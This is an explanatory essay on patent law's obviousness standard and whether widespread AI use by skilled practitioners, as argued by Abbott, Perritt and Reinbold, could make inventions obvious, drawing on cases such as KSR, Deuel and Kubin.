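# Does the obviousness standard in patent law survive when skilled practitioners routinely use AI?

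## What makes an invention obvious in patent law?

A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term, usually twenty years from filing. In return, the applicant publishes a description good enough for others in the field to repeat the work. The claims, which are numbered sentences at the end of the document, define what the patent protects. Examiners and judges test each claim separately, so they can reject one and uphold another.

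A patent claim must be new, which means only that no single earlier source shows the whole invention. The harder requirement is that the invention must not have been obvious, which European and international law call inventive step. A patent office can refuse a claim to a device that nobody has ever built because a competent worker in the field would have found it obvious to build. The US statute calls this imaginary worker a "person having ordinary skill in the art", which American lawyers shorten to PHOSITA or POSITA. A simpler term is the skilled person. AI creates a difficulty because courts model the skilled person on the people who actually work in a field, and those people now use AI.

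Prior art is everything the law treats as available to the public before the filing date, such as earlier patents, journal articles and products on sale. The filing date is usually the day the patent office received the application. An applicant can often rely on the date of an earlier application for the same invention, so US law uses the term "effective filing date".

### The statute and the Graham inquiries

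The American rule is section 103 of the patent statute (*Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*). It bars a patent if, before the effective filing date, the skilled person would have found the invention "as a whole" obvious despite its differences from the prior art.

Because an invention must be judged "as a whole", an examiner cannot pick out the one feature that differs and call it trivial. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) include the case of a wheel-balancing machine whose inventor made in one continuous piece what others bolted together from four. Other designers believed that such machines needed parts to damp vibration, and the one-piece structure removed that need. The court held that the invention would not have been obvious.

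The fixed date guards against hindsight, since most solutions look easy to someone who has just read them. Congress has moved the date, which under the older statute was when the inventor made the invention, but its purpose is the same. Examiners and judges must put the invention out of their minds and consider what people in the field knew on that date. A fact that was unknown then cannot support a finding of obviousness, even if it later turns out to have been true at the time.

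In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966) the Supreme Court broke the question into inquiries that courts and examiners still follow:

1. what the relevant prior art covers and teaches;
2. how the claimed invention differs from it;
3. the level of ordinary skill in the field;
4. real-world evidence for or against obviousness, such as commercial success, a long-felt need or the failure of others. Lawyers call this evidence objective indicia or secondary considerations.

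The answers are findings of fact. Whether they add up to obviousness is a question of law, which an appeals court decides afresh.

In *In Re Gpac Inc* (1995), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, applied these inquiries to a system for removing asbestos from buildings. Earlier systems sealed the work area, but this one opened it at one end, drew a steady current of air through to filters at the other, and had a flap that closed by itself if the air pressure failed. The examiner had cited twelve documents that had nothing to do with asbestos. Some described ventilation dampers, one an ultraclean room, and three the flaps of camping tents. The patent's owner objected that these belonged to an entirely different field, and the court agreed but still counted them. An earlier document is analogous art if it comes from the inventor's field or is reasonably pertinent to the inventor's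 problem, and a tent flap cut slightly larger than its opening solves the same sealing problem as the flap in the asbestos system. Documents that meet neither condition are excluded from the obviousness analysis.

The owner also pointed to the licences it had sold, the industry's adoption of the system and rivals' failure to develop alternatives. The court gave this evidence little weight because the owner had not shown that the success came from what the claims covered. Courts require this link, called a nexus, when they weigh objective indicia such as these.

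### How skilled is the skilled person?

Lawyers now cite *GPAC* mostly for the third inquiry, the level of ordinary skill in the field. The decision lists five factors that a court may consider: the type of problems that arise in the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the education of practitioners. Some factors may be missing in a given case, and one may outweigh the rest.

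The asbestos case shows how loosely courts determine the level of skill. The owner's experts testified that people in the trade had hands-on experience and little formal engineering education. The court considered this relevant but not decisive. It inferred a higher level of skill from a reference book showing that asbestos removal was dangerous, technically demanding and heavily regulated. The level of skill is therefore not simply the average education of the workforce. The USPTO cites a similar 1988 decision, in which its own appeal board refused to define the skilled person in semiconductor research as someone with a doctorate, because credentials do not define the skilled person.

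Courts can also consider other evidence. If separate teams reach the same invention at nearly the same time, courts treat that as strong evidence of what ordinary skill could do, though it does not decide the case. If a patent doesn't explain how to perform a step, the omission can be evidence that people in the field already knew how.

Courts have not said how to weigh these factors. Meara (2002), in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?*, counted six (an older version of the list included the inventor's own education) and complained that the Federal Circuit had offered "remarkably little guidance" on them. None of the five *GPAC* factors explicitly mentions the tools practitioners use, so courts have had to decide case by case how a new laboratory technique affects the standard.

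The level of skill matters because a more capable skilled person finds more things obvious. People who attack a patent therefore argue for a high level, and its owner argues for a low one. According to *Setting the Level of Skill May be Critical in Niche Arts*, a post on the legal blog Patents Post-Grant, such disputes seldom matter except in highly specialised fields, where they can matter a great deal. In *Daiichi v. Apotex*, a 2007 dispute over a treatment for ear infections described in the treatise chapter *Graham Factor (3)*, the trial court took the skilled person to be a paediatrician or general practitioner. The Federal Circuit called that clearly wrong and substituted a specialist in ear treatment with training in drug formulation, or a developer of such drugs. It then held the patent invalid for obviousness.

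### The adjustable pedal

For years the Federal Circuit assumed that the skilled person had very little imagination. Under its "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" test, a challenger could combine two earlier documents only by identifying some prompt to do so, whether in the prior art, the nature of the problem or the field's general knowledge. The court sometimes applied this test strictly. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), a case about a car's accelerator pedal, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that strict approach.

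Claim 4 of the patent covered an adjustable pedal, which a short driver can bring closer, with an electronic sensor that responds to a pivot that stays fixed as the pedal moves forward or back. Cars needed such sensors because computers were replacing the cable between pedal and engine. Every part already existed. A patent to Asano described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot. Another described a sensor on a pivot in the pedal assembly. In a third, Smith recommended mounting the sensor on a fixed part so that its wires would not chafe. Chevrolet had sold trucks with add-on sensors since 1994. Rixon's adjustable pedal even had a sensor, but it was in the footpad and its wires wore out. KSR, a parts maker, added an off-the-shelf sensor to its own adjustable pedal for General Motors, and Teleflex, which held the exclusive licence to the patent, sued.

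The full opinion, reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), records the level of skill as a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, plus familiarity with pedal controls. The Federal Circuit had held that such a person would have had no reason to turn to Asano, because Asano was solving a different problem, how to keep the force on the pedal constant. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The industry was moving to electronic throttles, so a designer had reason to upgrade existing pedals such as Asano's. Earlier patents supported putting the sensor on the pedal rather than the engine, and on the pedal's support rather than its footpad. Because the wires in Rixon's design wore, the designer also had reason to choose a part that does not move. The most obvious such part from which a sensor can easily read the pedal's position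 is the pivot.

No document contained that chain of reasoning, but the Court expected the skilled person to supply it. It described this person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can often fit several patents together like the pieces of a puzzle. Patent lawyers call this limited power of inference ordinary creativity.

The Federal Circuit had also dismissed the argument that the combination was merely "obvious to try". The Supreme Court revived that argument for cases where there is a design need or market pressure to solve a problem and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions. A skilled person then has good reason to work through the options, and if one of them "leads to the anticipated success", the result is probably the product of ordinary skill. The last condition, which the USPTO states as a "reasonable expectation of success", is important. Nobody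 doubted that a working sensor on a fixed pivot would report the pedal's position. Success was harder to predict for the battery in *United States v. Adams* (1966), which the Court discussed in the same opinion. Adams made seemingly simple substitutions, using water in place of the usual acid and electrodes of magnesium and cuprous chloride. His patent was upheld because the existing literature warned against electrodes of that type and the parts worked together unexpectedly well.

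Under *KSR*, a combination of known parts is still obvious only if there was a reason to put them together. The Court kept this idea, which it considered useful, from the older test. Nearly all inventions consist of things already known in some sense, so a challenger who shows only that each part existed has not shown that the whole was obvious. The court or examiner has to spell out the reason for combining them.

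The law presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, including the patent nobody cited and the article nobody read, but has only ordinary skill in using it and ordinary creativity in combining it. No working engineer knows that much, so the presumption makes more sense as a rule about ownership than as a description of real inventors. The Court in *KSR* quoted an older statement that a patent that merely unites old elements "withdraws what already is known into the field of its monopoly". This happens whether or not the inventor had ever come across those elements. The main limit on the presumption is the requirement that prior art be analogous, because nobody expects an inventor to have searched every distant field.

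### Could and would: the European approach

The European Patent Office addresses the same question with a more structured method, called the problem-and-solution approach. The examiner first picks the closest prior art, usually a single document with a similar purpose and many features in common with the claim. The examiner then identifies how the claim differs from it and what technical effect the difference has. The "objective technical problem" is how to change the closest prior art to obtain that effect. This need not be the problem the inventor had in mind, and its wording must not give away the solution. Finally, the examiner decides whether a skilled person who started from the closest prior art and faced that problem would have arrived at the claim.

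Asano's design is a natural starting point for assessing the pedal, which differs from it by having a sensor at the fixed pivot. The sensor lets a computer read the pedal's position while the wiring stays still. The problem is therefore how to adapt Asano's pedal to an electronic throttle without wearing out the wires. Smith's patent addressed this wear, so the skilled person had a reason to follow it.

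European examiners ask whether the skilled person would have made the change, as well as whether they could have. They look for something in the prior art, possibly only implicit, that would have prompted the change in the expectation of solving the problem or gaining some advantage. They require this because somebody could have made almost any combination of known parts, especially in a field where trying things now takes little effort. American cases draw a similar distinction less formally. In *KSR*, the Court found that the skilled person could have combined Asano with a sensor and also "would have seen the benefits of doing so".

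Sometimes the hard part of an invention is finding the cause of a problem. One American case in the USPTO guidelines concerned a two-compartment mixing vial that leaked liquid into its dry side. People in the field thought that moisture was getting around the plug through tiny cracks in the glass. The inventor discovered that it was passing through the rubber plug itself. After that, it was not difficult to find the remedy, a less permeable rubber with a silicone coating. The court counted the discovery of the cause as part of the invention.

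### How the invention came about, and who made it

The last sentence of Section 103 has become newly important: "Patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made." Congress included it in the Patent Act of 1952. Some judges had previously required a "flash of creative genius", and the Supreme Court in *Graham* read the sentence as ending that requirement. An invention that took ten years of trial and error is therefore judged by the same standard as one that came from a sudden insight. But even a brilliant idea is unpatentable if it would have been obvious to the skilled person.

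On its face, section 103 does not make a claim unpatentable just because an AI system found the answer. But that rule concerns the history of one invention. It leaves open how capable the skilled person is, which depends on how the field in general works. The whole profession's use of AI may therefore affect obviousness, even though one researcher's use of it on a particular project is legally irrelevant.

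Inventorship is a separate question from obviousness, and a nonobvious claim can still fail because no human conceived the invention. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced guidance from 2024, limits inventorship to natural persons and treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. To be an inventor, a person who worked with AI must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. The guidance does not bind the courts, and judges had not ruled on its approach as of November 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026).

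## Why might AI make everything obvious?

The best-known version of this worry comes from Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), he argued that once researchers in a field routinely use machines that can invent, the law should judge obviousness from the standpoint of someone who has such a machine, and perhaps of the machine itself. He expected more inventions to become obvious as the machines improved, and thought it possible that one day all of them would be, which would mean "the end of patents, at least as they are now".

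### Abbott's premises

Abbott starts from the settled rule that as workers in a field become more capable, the skilled person does too, and more becomes obvious. He argues that workers' tools should also count, and proposes adding "technologies used by active workers" to the five factors from *GPAC*. He is proposing a change to the law, though a modest one, since courts can already consider how sophisticated a field's technology is. His reason comes from *KSR*, where the Supreme Court warned that progress suffers when patents cover advances that would have come "in the ordinary course without real innovation".

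Abbott's next premise is that computers already make researchers more knowledgeable and creative by searching the literature, analysing data and finding patterns. That was true in 2019 and is more so now. He also claims that some machines had by then invented things on their own. He calls an AI system an inventive machine if a human who made the same contribution would count as an inventor, and he used the same definition in comments to the USPTO. A program that runs simulations for a battery designer does not qualify, though it still makes the designer more capable.

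Abbott's evidence for inventive machines is thin. He cites a 1998 patent on the output of a neural network called the Creativity Machine, and an antenna that a machine designed for a NASA mission in 2006. He also investigated a claim that an early AI program, Eurisko, had earned a patent for a chip design. Stanford University had applied for one in 1980 on behalf of the people who built the chip, but abandoned the application in 1984. Abbott accepted that human researchers were still the norm in every field in 2019.

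He predicted that this would change because of cost. Training a scientist is expensive and few people can do the work, but a company can copy software for almost nothing. Once a system outperforms the average industry researcher, its owner could replace most of the workforce with copies of it. He expected this to happen unevenly. For example, machines might become the usual way to find new uses for existing drugs while people still did most of the research on new drug targets.

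The most contestable premise is Abbott's legal claim that when inventive machines are the standard means of research in a field, the skilled person should become a person using one, or simply the machine. He prefers the machine because that makes clear where the inventing happens, but he thinks that under either definition the average worker can now invent. This fits awkwardly with existing law, since the Federal Circuit has described the skilled person as someone who follows conventional wisdom and does not set out to innovate. Abbott replies that inventiveness is relative, so a machine whose output has become routine counts as skilled rather than inventive.

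Abbott's argument that AI will make every invention obvious, and not just more of them, depends on the prediction that machines will improve without limit. He is inconsistent about how sure he is of this. Early in the article he writes that there "may be no limit" to how intelligent computers become, and later that there "is no limit". The difference matters because machines that levelled off at some high level would make many inventions obvious, but not all. Abbott takes the confident position in his book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020): "To a superintelligent AI, everything will be obvious."

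He divides the change into five stages. In the table, specialised AI means a system built for particular problems, general AI one that can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligent AI one that surpasses people.

| Stage | Who invents | Who the skilled person is | When, as Abbott saw it in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People | A person | Past, ending by 1998 |
| II | Mainly people, with some specialised AI | A person aided by computers | Present |
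| III | People and specialised AI in competition | A person aided by AI or, in some fields, the AI | Near future |
| IV | Specialised and general AI, both outdoing people | General AI aided by specialised AI | Perhaps 25 years away |
| V | Superintelligent AI | Superintelligent AI | Long term |

Abbott illustrates the stages with a real dispute, *Mobil Oil v. Amoco Chemicals*, over catalysts for refining petroleum. Mobil's expert said the skilled person had a bachelor's degree and two to three years of experience. Amoco, which was challenging the patents, said the person had a doctorate and several years of experience. The court settled on a master's degree and two or three years. In Abbott's second stage, this chemist also has a database of every known catalyst and a program that tests variations on a design. A catalyst very similar to one already used to make ammonia might then be obvious,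 because the computer could do all the checking that it suited the new purpose. He imagines that about ten years later, the chemist just specifies the properties wanted and an AI system returns a design. The court would then ask what would have been obvious to that system.

### Perritt's version

Perritt (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Flash of Inspiration*, but he is writing about chatbots that anyone can already use on a phone, not general AI. Henry Perritt, an emeritus professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law who holds fifteen patents, thinks a person in any technical field who made no use of them would be unusual. If AI can invent nearly anything on request, and the skilled person has the same AI, the result is a world where "everything is invented, but nothing is patentable".

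Abbott focuses mostly on machines that invent, while Perritt puts more weight on how chatbots help someone argue that an invention was obvious. Chatbots can find documents by concept, regardless of their wording or index categories. They can explain a paper from a remote field to an engineer who couldn't otherwise follow it, and point out connections between seemingly unrelated fields. They also make it easy to produce the reason *KSR* requires for combining two documents, and they can work through an almost unlimited number of possible experiments. The threat Perritt describes therefore affects several parts of the obviousness test, while the one Abbott describes mainly affects the level of skill.

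Perritt nevertheless thinks some inventions will remain nonobvious. He contrasts Thomas Edison, who had his staff try everything until something worked, with Nikola Tesla, who said the idea for his alternating-current motor came to him suddenly during a walk in a Budapest park. Perritt argues that AI can imitate Edison but cannot have flashes of insight, because language models learn from what people have already written, and nobody has yet written down a new insight. Abbott sees no such limit on AI. He thinks a person with an unusual insight might still get a patent, but only while machines cannot easily recreate it.

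### Is AI creative enough for the argument to work?

Reinbold (2020), an early critic of Abbott, argued in *Taking Artificial Intelligence Beyond the Turing Test* that universal obviousness assumes an independent and creative AI that "does not yet exist", and put superintelligence at least twenty years away. He thought worries about AI inventors were based on science fiction. In practice, he argued, the user gathers the data, decides whether to label it, chooses the type of machine learning and sets the goal. Because the user controls so much, Reinbold would set the level of skill by what the user knows and does.

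This description of AI is out of date in late 2026. Engineers now type requests in ordinary language into a general-purpose model that someone else trained, so they no longer make most of the choices Reinbold lists. The claim about creativity also looks weaker. Even Perritt, who denies that AI can have flashes of insight, finds current models "imaginative in suggesting inventions", although the ones he used on an earlier patent were more like brainstorming partners than master craftsmen.

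Perritt's own barrier is also open to doubt, because a model might combine things people have written down to reach an idea that nobody has written down. In a footnote, Perritt cites a contrary view from D. K. Simonton, who argued in 2003 that scientific creativity can be modelled accurately as a partly random process of combination. If Simonton is right, Tesla's way of inventing is closer to Edison's than Perritt supposes. Reinbold was therefore too quick to treat creativity as missing altogether, but a model that suggests good ideas is still far from a machine to which everything is obvious.

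Reinbold's objection only postpones Abbott's conclusion. He places his own analysis in Abbott's second and third stages, and he concedes that AI nearly eliminates the time, labour and cost of exploring reasonable options. That is enough to raise the standard well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Perritt's account of designing a drone to protect farm animals from predators shows how hard it is to separate human insight from machine output. He consulted four chatbots during the design. He lists three possible flashes of insight of his own, including the idea of detecting predators by their heat instead of by recognising pictures of them. But thermal detection was also among the techniques the chatbots returned, and he had already mentioned infrared sensors in his question to them.

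### Why a powerful tool does not make every solution obvious

Even if every engineer has a machine that can solve most problems, it doesn't follow that a given patent claim is obvious, because a claim covers particular solutions. A machine asked how to stop a valve leaking might produce forty designs that work without producing the one in the patent. Abbott's premises support the conclusion that average workers will routinely come up with things good enough to patent. For everything to be obvious, they would also have to be led to each specific thing that other people try to patent.

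Someone also has to give the machine a problem. *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), a post on the patent law blog Written Description that appeared before Abbott's paper was published, argues that the difficult part of many inventions is coming up with the problem, and that what a machine finds depends on how somebody has described the task. In the USPTO guidelines' example of the leaking vial, people in the field blamed the seal, so they would have asked a machine for a tighter one. Given the real cause, the machine would probably have suggested a less permeable plug straight away. Abbott expects general AI to find problems as well as solve them, which would make this obstacle temporary.

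Even if AI makes searching easy, what it finds is not necessarily obvious. In *In re Kubin* (2009), which Reinbold discusses, the Federal Circuit described two situations where an approach may be obvious to try but the result is still not obvious. In one, researchers would have had to vary every parameter or try each of many possibilities, with nothing in the prior art to show which mattered. In the other, the prior art recommended a promising general approach but gave only general guidance on how to make it work. Reinbold worries that these limits mean little when a machine can vary all the parameters without fatigue. Perritt goes further and suggests that if no amount of experimentation is too much, researchers can reasonably expect any combination to succeed.

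That argument conflates two expectations. Someone who can test a million compounds may be confident that one of them will work, yet have no reason to expect it of the particular compound that does. *Kubin* depends on what the prior art indicated, and cheaper testing does not change that. A model that could reliably predict which compound would work would supply the missing direction. So the argument is probably strongest where models predict results well, and weaker where someone still has to run the experiment.

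A further limit is that even a very intelligent machine may be unable to work out a fact that nobody has measured or published. Abbott accepts that those with non-public data could still get patents. For example, a health insurer could use the records of millions of members to find new uses for old drugs. He expects private data to matter less as machines learn to do more with less data. The "everything" in his title depends heavily on how much less it matters, because even unlimited reasoning about published chemistry may not reveal how a drug affects patients.

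Perritt's own experiments also suggest that AI does not classify everything as obvious. He gave ChatGPT and Claude two of his patents, one for a radio transceiver and one for a drone that exercises pets, and asked what would motivate anyone to combine them. Both answers were that there was no real motivation. When he replaced the radio with a cattle-herding drone, Claude's answer was that the combination would probably be obvious. He also asked Claude about William Shockley's patent on the junction transistor, a foundation of modern electronics. Claude's answer was that the invention was probably not obvious in light of two earlier inventors' work.

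These are a few informal trials, and the transistor is so famous that a model trained on its history could hardly judge it without hindsight. The trials show only that a chatbot asked to apply the legal test does not automatically find a claim obvious. Perritt did not test the separate question of what an engineer with a chatbot would have invented.

According to the Written Description post, few cases seem to depend on how skilled the skilled person is, so replacing that person with a cleverer machine, as in Abbott's argument, might change little in practice. This objection applies less to Perritt's version, because courts and examiners routinely argue about reasons to combine documents.

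### Three ways the standard could fail

The obviousness standard could fail by rejecting nearly everything, letting too much through, or giving no usable answer. Perritt is the most worried about mass rejection, although he believes that patent lawyers can avoid it by drafting claims around flashes of insight. Reinbold also fears it, because he thinks reluctance to reward machines could bias decision-makers towards finding all AI-assisted inventions obvious. He adds that uncertainty about patents discourages the investment that research needs. Abbott predicts mass rejection in the long run but is fairly relaxed about it, since he doubts that inventors will need patents by then.

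Abbott worries about the opposite failure. If courts keep measuring obviousness against an unaided human while real researchers use inventive machines, average workers will be able to patent their routine output. A company with a new product would then have to find out which patents cover it, assess them and negotiate licences, and some owners would refuse. Abbott warns that too many patents can slow innovation and, where they cover essential medicines, even lead to deaths. Reinbold shares some of this concern and thinks that unless the law adapts, many people will get patents for what the AI achieved.

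Both failures could happen at once. An examiner who uses AI to search every field and suggest reasons for combining documents might reject a good application, while a court that relies on experts' memories of working without AI might uphold a patent on something any chatbot user could have produced.

The Written Description post mostly warns that the obviousness standard may give no usable answer, because the law never explains what it means for a difference from the prior art to be "obvious" to the skilled person. It might mean that the idea was easy to think of, or that someone would have produced the invention even without the prospect of a patent. The two meanings give different answers for drugs, where many promising candidates are already easy to think of but companies want patents before they will pay for clinical trials. Making the skilled person more intelligent does not settle which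 meaning is right.

Abbott admits that people would find it even harder to imagine what is obvious to a machine than what is obvious to another person, which is partly why he suggests checking whether a machine can reproduce the invention. Perritt considers this difficulty solved because one can now ask the machine, but his own trials give some reason for doubt. Claude first answered that a display patent would probably survive, then, after he told it to search more widely, that the patent was probably obvious. In another trial, it found a patent obvious because of a document filed three days after the patent application, which Perritt says was not prior art.

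## Have new research tools raised the standard before?

The closest precedent for the argument about AI is gene cloning. As researchers got better at isolating genes, US courts had to decide whether a gene that any competent laboratory could find was still patentable. The Federal Circuit ruled for the applicants in a 1995 case and against the applicants in a 2009 case. Cloning had become more reliable by then, but the law had also changed, and the legal change probably mattered more.

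### A routine method and an unknown gene

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a protein. DNA is a string of chemical bases of four kinds, and each group of three bases, called a codon, specifies one of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. To find the gene for a known protein, a researcher could work out part of the protein's amino acid sequence, make a short radioactive piece of DNA likely to match that part of the gene, and use this probe to pick the gene out of a "library" of DNA copied from some tissue.

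Thomas Deuel and three colleagues did this for a growth factor that helps repair damaged tissue. They determined the first 25 amino acids of the protein from cow uterus, isolated the cow gene with a probe, and used that gene to find the human one in a placenta library. They claimed the two DNA molecules they had found and, in broader claims, every DNA sequence that would produce the cow or human protein.

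The examiner rejected all of this by combining two documents. A European patent application by Peter Bohlen described a growth factor from brain tissue and gave its first 19 amino acids, which matched Deuel's. A 1982 laboratory manual by Maniatis and others explained general methods for cloning genes. The Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences, then the USPTO's internal appeal body, agreed with the examiner and remarked that examiners constantly told it cloning was routine. Before the appeal, BioWorld reported that patenting DNA could become much harder if Deuel's side lost, and a biotechnology trade association filed a brief supporting that side.

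The applicants won at the Federal Circuit in *In Re Thomas F. Deuel* (1995). The judges reasoned that Deuel had claimed molecules, not a method, so the existence of a general cloning method was "essentially irrelevant" unless the prior art also suggested those molecules. Bohlen's protein did not suggest them, because most amino acids have more than one codon. Deuel's protein had 168 amino acids, with roughly three codons for each, so about 10<sup>80</sup> DNA sequences could produce it. Nobody could have told from the protein which one the cell used, and the court concluded that "[w]hat cannot be contemplated or conceived cannot be obvious."

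This reasoning is weak because a researcher can be confident of getting the gene without knowing its sequence beforehand. A probe retrieves whatever sequence the cell contains. The court did recognise that a tool might matter for the broader claims. It said a skilled person who had the protein's complete amino acid sequence might identify every DNA sequence that could produce it, "perhaps with the aid of a computer". Bohlen had published only part of the amino acid sequence, so the court reversed the rejection of those claims too.

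The patent office read *Deuel* narrowly. In *Ex parte Goldgaber*, decided soon afterward, the Board again rejected claims to newly isolated DNA because the protein and general cloning methods were known (Holman 2009, *In re Kubin*). A US contribution to the JPO's *Trilateral Project 24.1-Biotechnology*, a comparison of practice in Japan, Europe and the United States, likewise denied that *Deuel* had set an automatic rule for DNA.

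### What had changed by Kubin

Marek Kubin and Raymond Goodwin claimed DNA for NAIL, a protein that helps activate natural killer cells, which attack tumours and viruses. The protein sits on the surface of these cells. An earlier patent to Valiante described the same protein under the name p38. It also described an antibody that sticks to the protein and a five-step procedure for using the antibody to find the gene, but it disclosed neither the protein's amino acid sequence nor the gene's DNA sequence. For laboratory details, it referred readers to a 1989 manual by Sambrook and others.

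That manual was the second edition of the one cited against Deuel, so the evidence about technique differed less than the opposite results might suggest. The prior art cited against Kubin and Goodwin gave much more specific directions. Bohlen had suggested that his growth factor was found only in the brain, whereas Deuel searched uterus and placenta, and the 1982 manual did not explain how to choose the right tissue or design the probe. Valiante, by contrast, named the cells and the antibody, which was commercially available. Another team, led by Mathew, had also published the cloning of the mouse version of the gene.

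The legal change came from *KSR*, in which the Supreme Court criticised the Federal Circuit for relying on *Deuel*'s statement that "obvious to try" is not enough. In *In re Kubin* (2009), the Federal Circuit accepted that *KSR* had discredited that part of *Deuel*. It held that a skilled person had every reason to look for the NAIL gene, because its protein plays a role in the immune response, and could reasonably expect to find it given the "well-known and reliable nature" of cloning and sequencing. The court also refused to exempt biotechnology from *KSR* as an unpredictable field, and called the result "profoundly" predictable.

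Kubin and Goodwin would have had a better chance under the *Deuel* rule, because the court would have treated Valiante's and Sambrook's cloning methods as largely irrelevant. They might still have lost, since Mathew's team had already cloned the similar mouse gene, and the court in *Deuel* accepted that a closely related molecule in the prior art can make a new one obvious. It is also unclear whether Deuel would have lost under *Kubin*, because Bohlen and the manual left more for a researcher to work out. Better tools did not raise the standard on their own. Examiners had been calling cloning routine since at least 1993, but this could have little effect until the court accepted that an easy way of finding a molecule is relevant to whether the molecule is obvious.

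Noonan (2007), criticising the Board's earlier decision against Kubin, argued that the Board had confused an obvious method with an obvious molecule, as it had in *Deuel*. The Federal Circuit answered that, on the evidence, Valiante's procedure would give any skilled person the claimed DNA. This is persuasive for cloning, where the antibody picks out one natural protein and leads to its gene, but less persuasive for a tool that could return many different answers. In *The Struggling Hypothetical*, an article about AI in drug development, Ni (2026) notes that an AI model can give different outputs from identical inputs. Ten laboratories cloning the same gene should all get much the same sequence, but they might get ten different molecules if they asked an AI system for a drug.

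The evidence that Valiante's procedure worked was also weaker than "reliable" suggests. Kwan (2010) describes the method as prophetic, meaning that the patent described it without reporting that anyone had carried it out. Courts presume that an issued US patent teaches readers how to do what it describes, even when its examples are prophetic, and Holman considers such presumptions critical to the outcome. An AI-written description of an experiment would raise the same problem in an issued patent.

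Kubin and Goodwin had also undermined their own case. Their application said that others could obtain the DNA by "standard biochemical methods" and cited Sambrook's manual, so the court would not let them argue that the manual gave too little guidance. An applicant who calls an AI tool standard to satisfy the disclosure requirements could face the same problem. Kubin and Goodwin had discovered that NAIL binds to another protein, CD48, with important effects on killer cells, but this did not help them. The court treated binding as a property that the protein had all along, and finding a new property of something obvious does not make the thing itself patentable.

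### What happened to biotechnology patents

Vensko and Ferguson (2010), in *Research Discoveries after Kubin*, described the decision as replacing the old rule for DNA patents with one under which a general method of isolating DNA does bear on whether the DNA is obvious. Four years after the ruling, Ilag and Monroe (2013) examined how the USPTO was applying it to DNA fragments. By their summary, the court reasoned that the prior art had made isolating and characterising the sequences "a rather straightforward project".

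The number of patents *Kubin* prevented is hard to estimate. Publicly available genome sequences were already making many human genes part of the prior art, which would have defeated later claims to them anyway. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the Supreme Court held that isolating naturally occurring DNA does not make it eligible for a patent. *Kubin* still mattered for DNA copied in the laboratory from a cell's messenger RNA, which remained eligible. Any fall in gene patents after 2013 therefore has more than one explanation.

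Biotechnology remained patentable after the decision, which concerned a gene whose protein was already known and which others had published a way to find. Someone who discovered a previously unknown protein or designed a new antibody would have a much stronger case for a patent. This counts against the idea that everything in a field becomes obvious once a powerful tool becomes ordinary. But cloning is a narrow tool, and people could move on to problems it did not solve. Abbott's argument is about machines that would help with the new problems too, and the history of cloning can't rule out such machines.

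### Expensive work can still be routine

*Pfizer v. Apotex* (2007), which the Federal Circuit decided shortly before *KSR*, suggests that making research cheaper, as AI does, matters less legally than one might expect. Pfizer had patented amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, and preferred to make it as a maleate salt. The maleate tablets were sticky and chemically unstable, so Pfizer's chemists tried other salts. Pfizer patented one of them, the besylate, and sold it as Norvasc.

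Any chemist looking for a replacement could consult a published list of 53 salt-forming ingredients in approved drugs. Besylate accounted for only 0.25 per cent of those drugs, but most of the other ingredients were also rare. Several earlier patents had described besylate as improving the solubility or stability of other drugs. One of Pfizer's inventors testified that it would have been a mistake to choose an ingredient with no record of use. The trial court found that in 1986 nobody could reliably predict whether a particular salt would form or exactly how it would behave. The Federal Circuit accepted this finding and still held the patent invalid, because the skilled person needs only a reasonable expectation of success.

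Pfizer had also pointed to the work involved. Ni quotes the court's reply that an experiment may require "extensive time, money, and effort" and still be arguably routine to a person of ordinary skill. Ni argues from this that expense is no reason for courts to exclude AI from the skilled person's equipment. The reply also implies that if the law already treated laborious screening as routine, using a machine to do the same screening cheaply does not change its legal status. AI would change the result mainly where it makes practical a search that no one in the field would otherwise have attempted, or predicts which options are likely to work.

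Judges Newman, Lourie and Rader each dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case, according to Mondaq's *Over Three Dissents, Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Norvasc® Decision*. Lourie had written *Deuel*, and Rader would later write *Kubin*. One of the dissents in *Pfizer v. Apotex (Formerly Known as Torpharm)* objected that many, if not most, drugs come from routine screening or trial and error, and that section 103 forbids courts to count this against their patentability. The objection is good if a court relies on how Pfizer's own chemists worked, but weaker if the evidence shows what any ordinary chemist would have done with the list.

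In England, the Court of Appeal's *Genentech Inc's Patent* (1989) concerned a clot-dissolving protein made by genetic engineering. The legal scholar Olga Gurgula cites the case for the proposition that the skilled team has the best available equipment. On that view, an English court could assume that researchers had a leading AI system before most of them used one. American law, which emphasizes ordinary skill, seems to credit skilled researchers with less, since the decision in *Kubin* rested on techniques that were already well known.

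A later English case goes further than the American ones on screening. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Court of Appeal confirms revocation of Herceptin formulation patents* (2016) explains that the skilled person would have expected some of the formulations tested to work and others to fail. The court upheld the revocation even though that person could not have said in advance which would succeed. Lord Justice Floyd added that the availability of routine screening will often not be enough to make an invention obvious. Even so, an applicant who used AI to screen candidates might find it harder in England to rely on the argument that nobody could have predicted which one would work.

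### Do courts overlook information technology?

These cases are about laboratory techniques. Ryan Whalen argued in *Second-Order Obviousness* (2015) that information and communication technologies also make inventions more obvious, and that courts often overlook them. According to Ni, Whalen proposed that judicial instructions explicitly mention the technological tools available to inventors and their effect on invention. Four years later, Abbott proposed adding technology to the *GPAC* factors.

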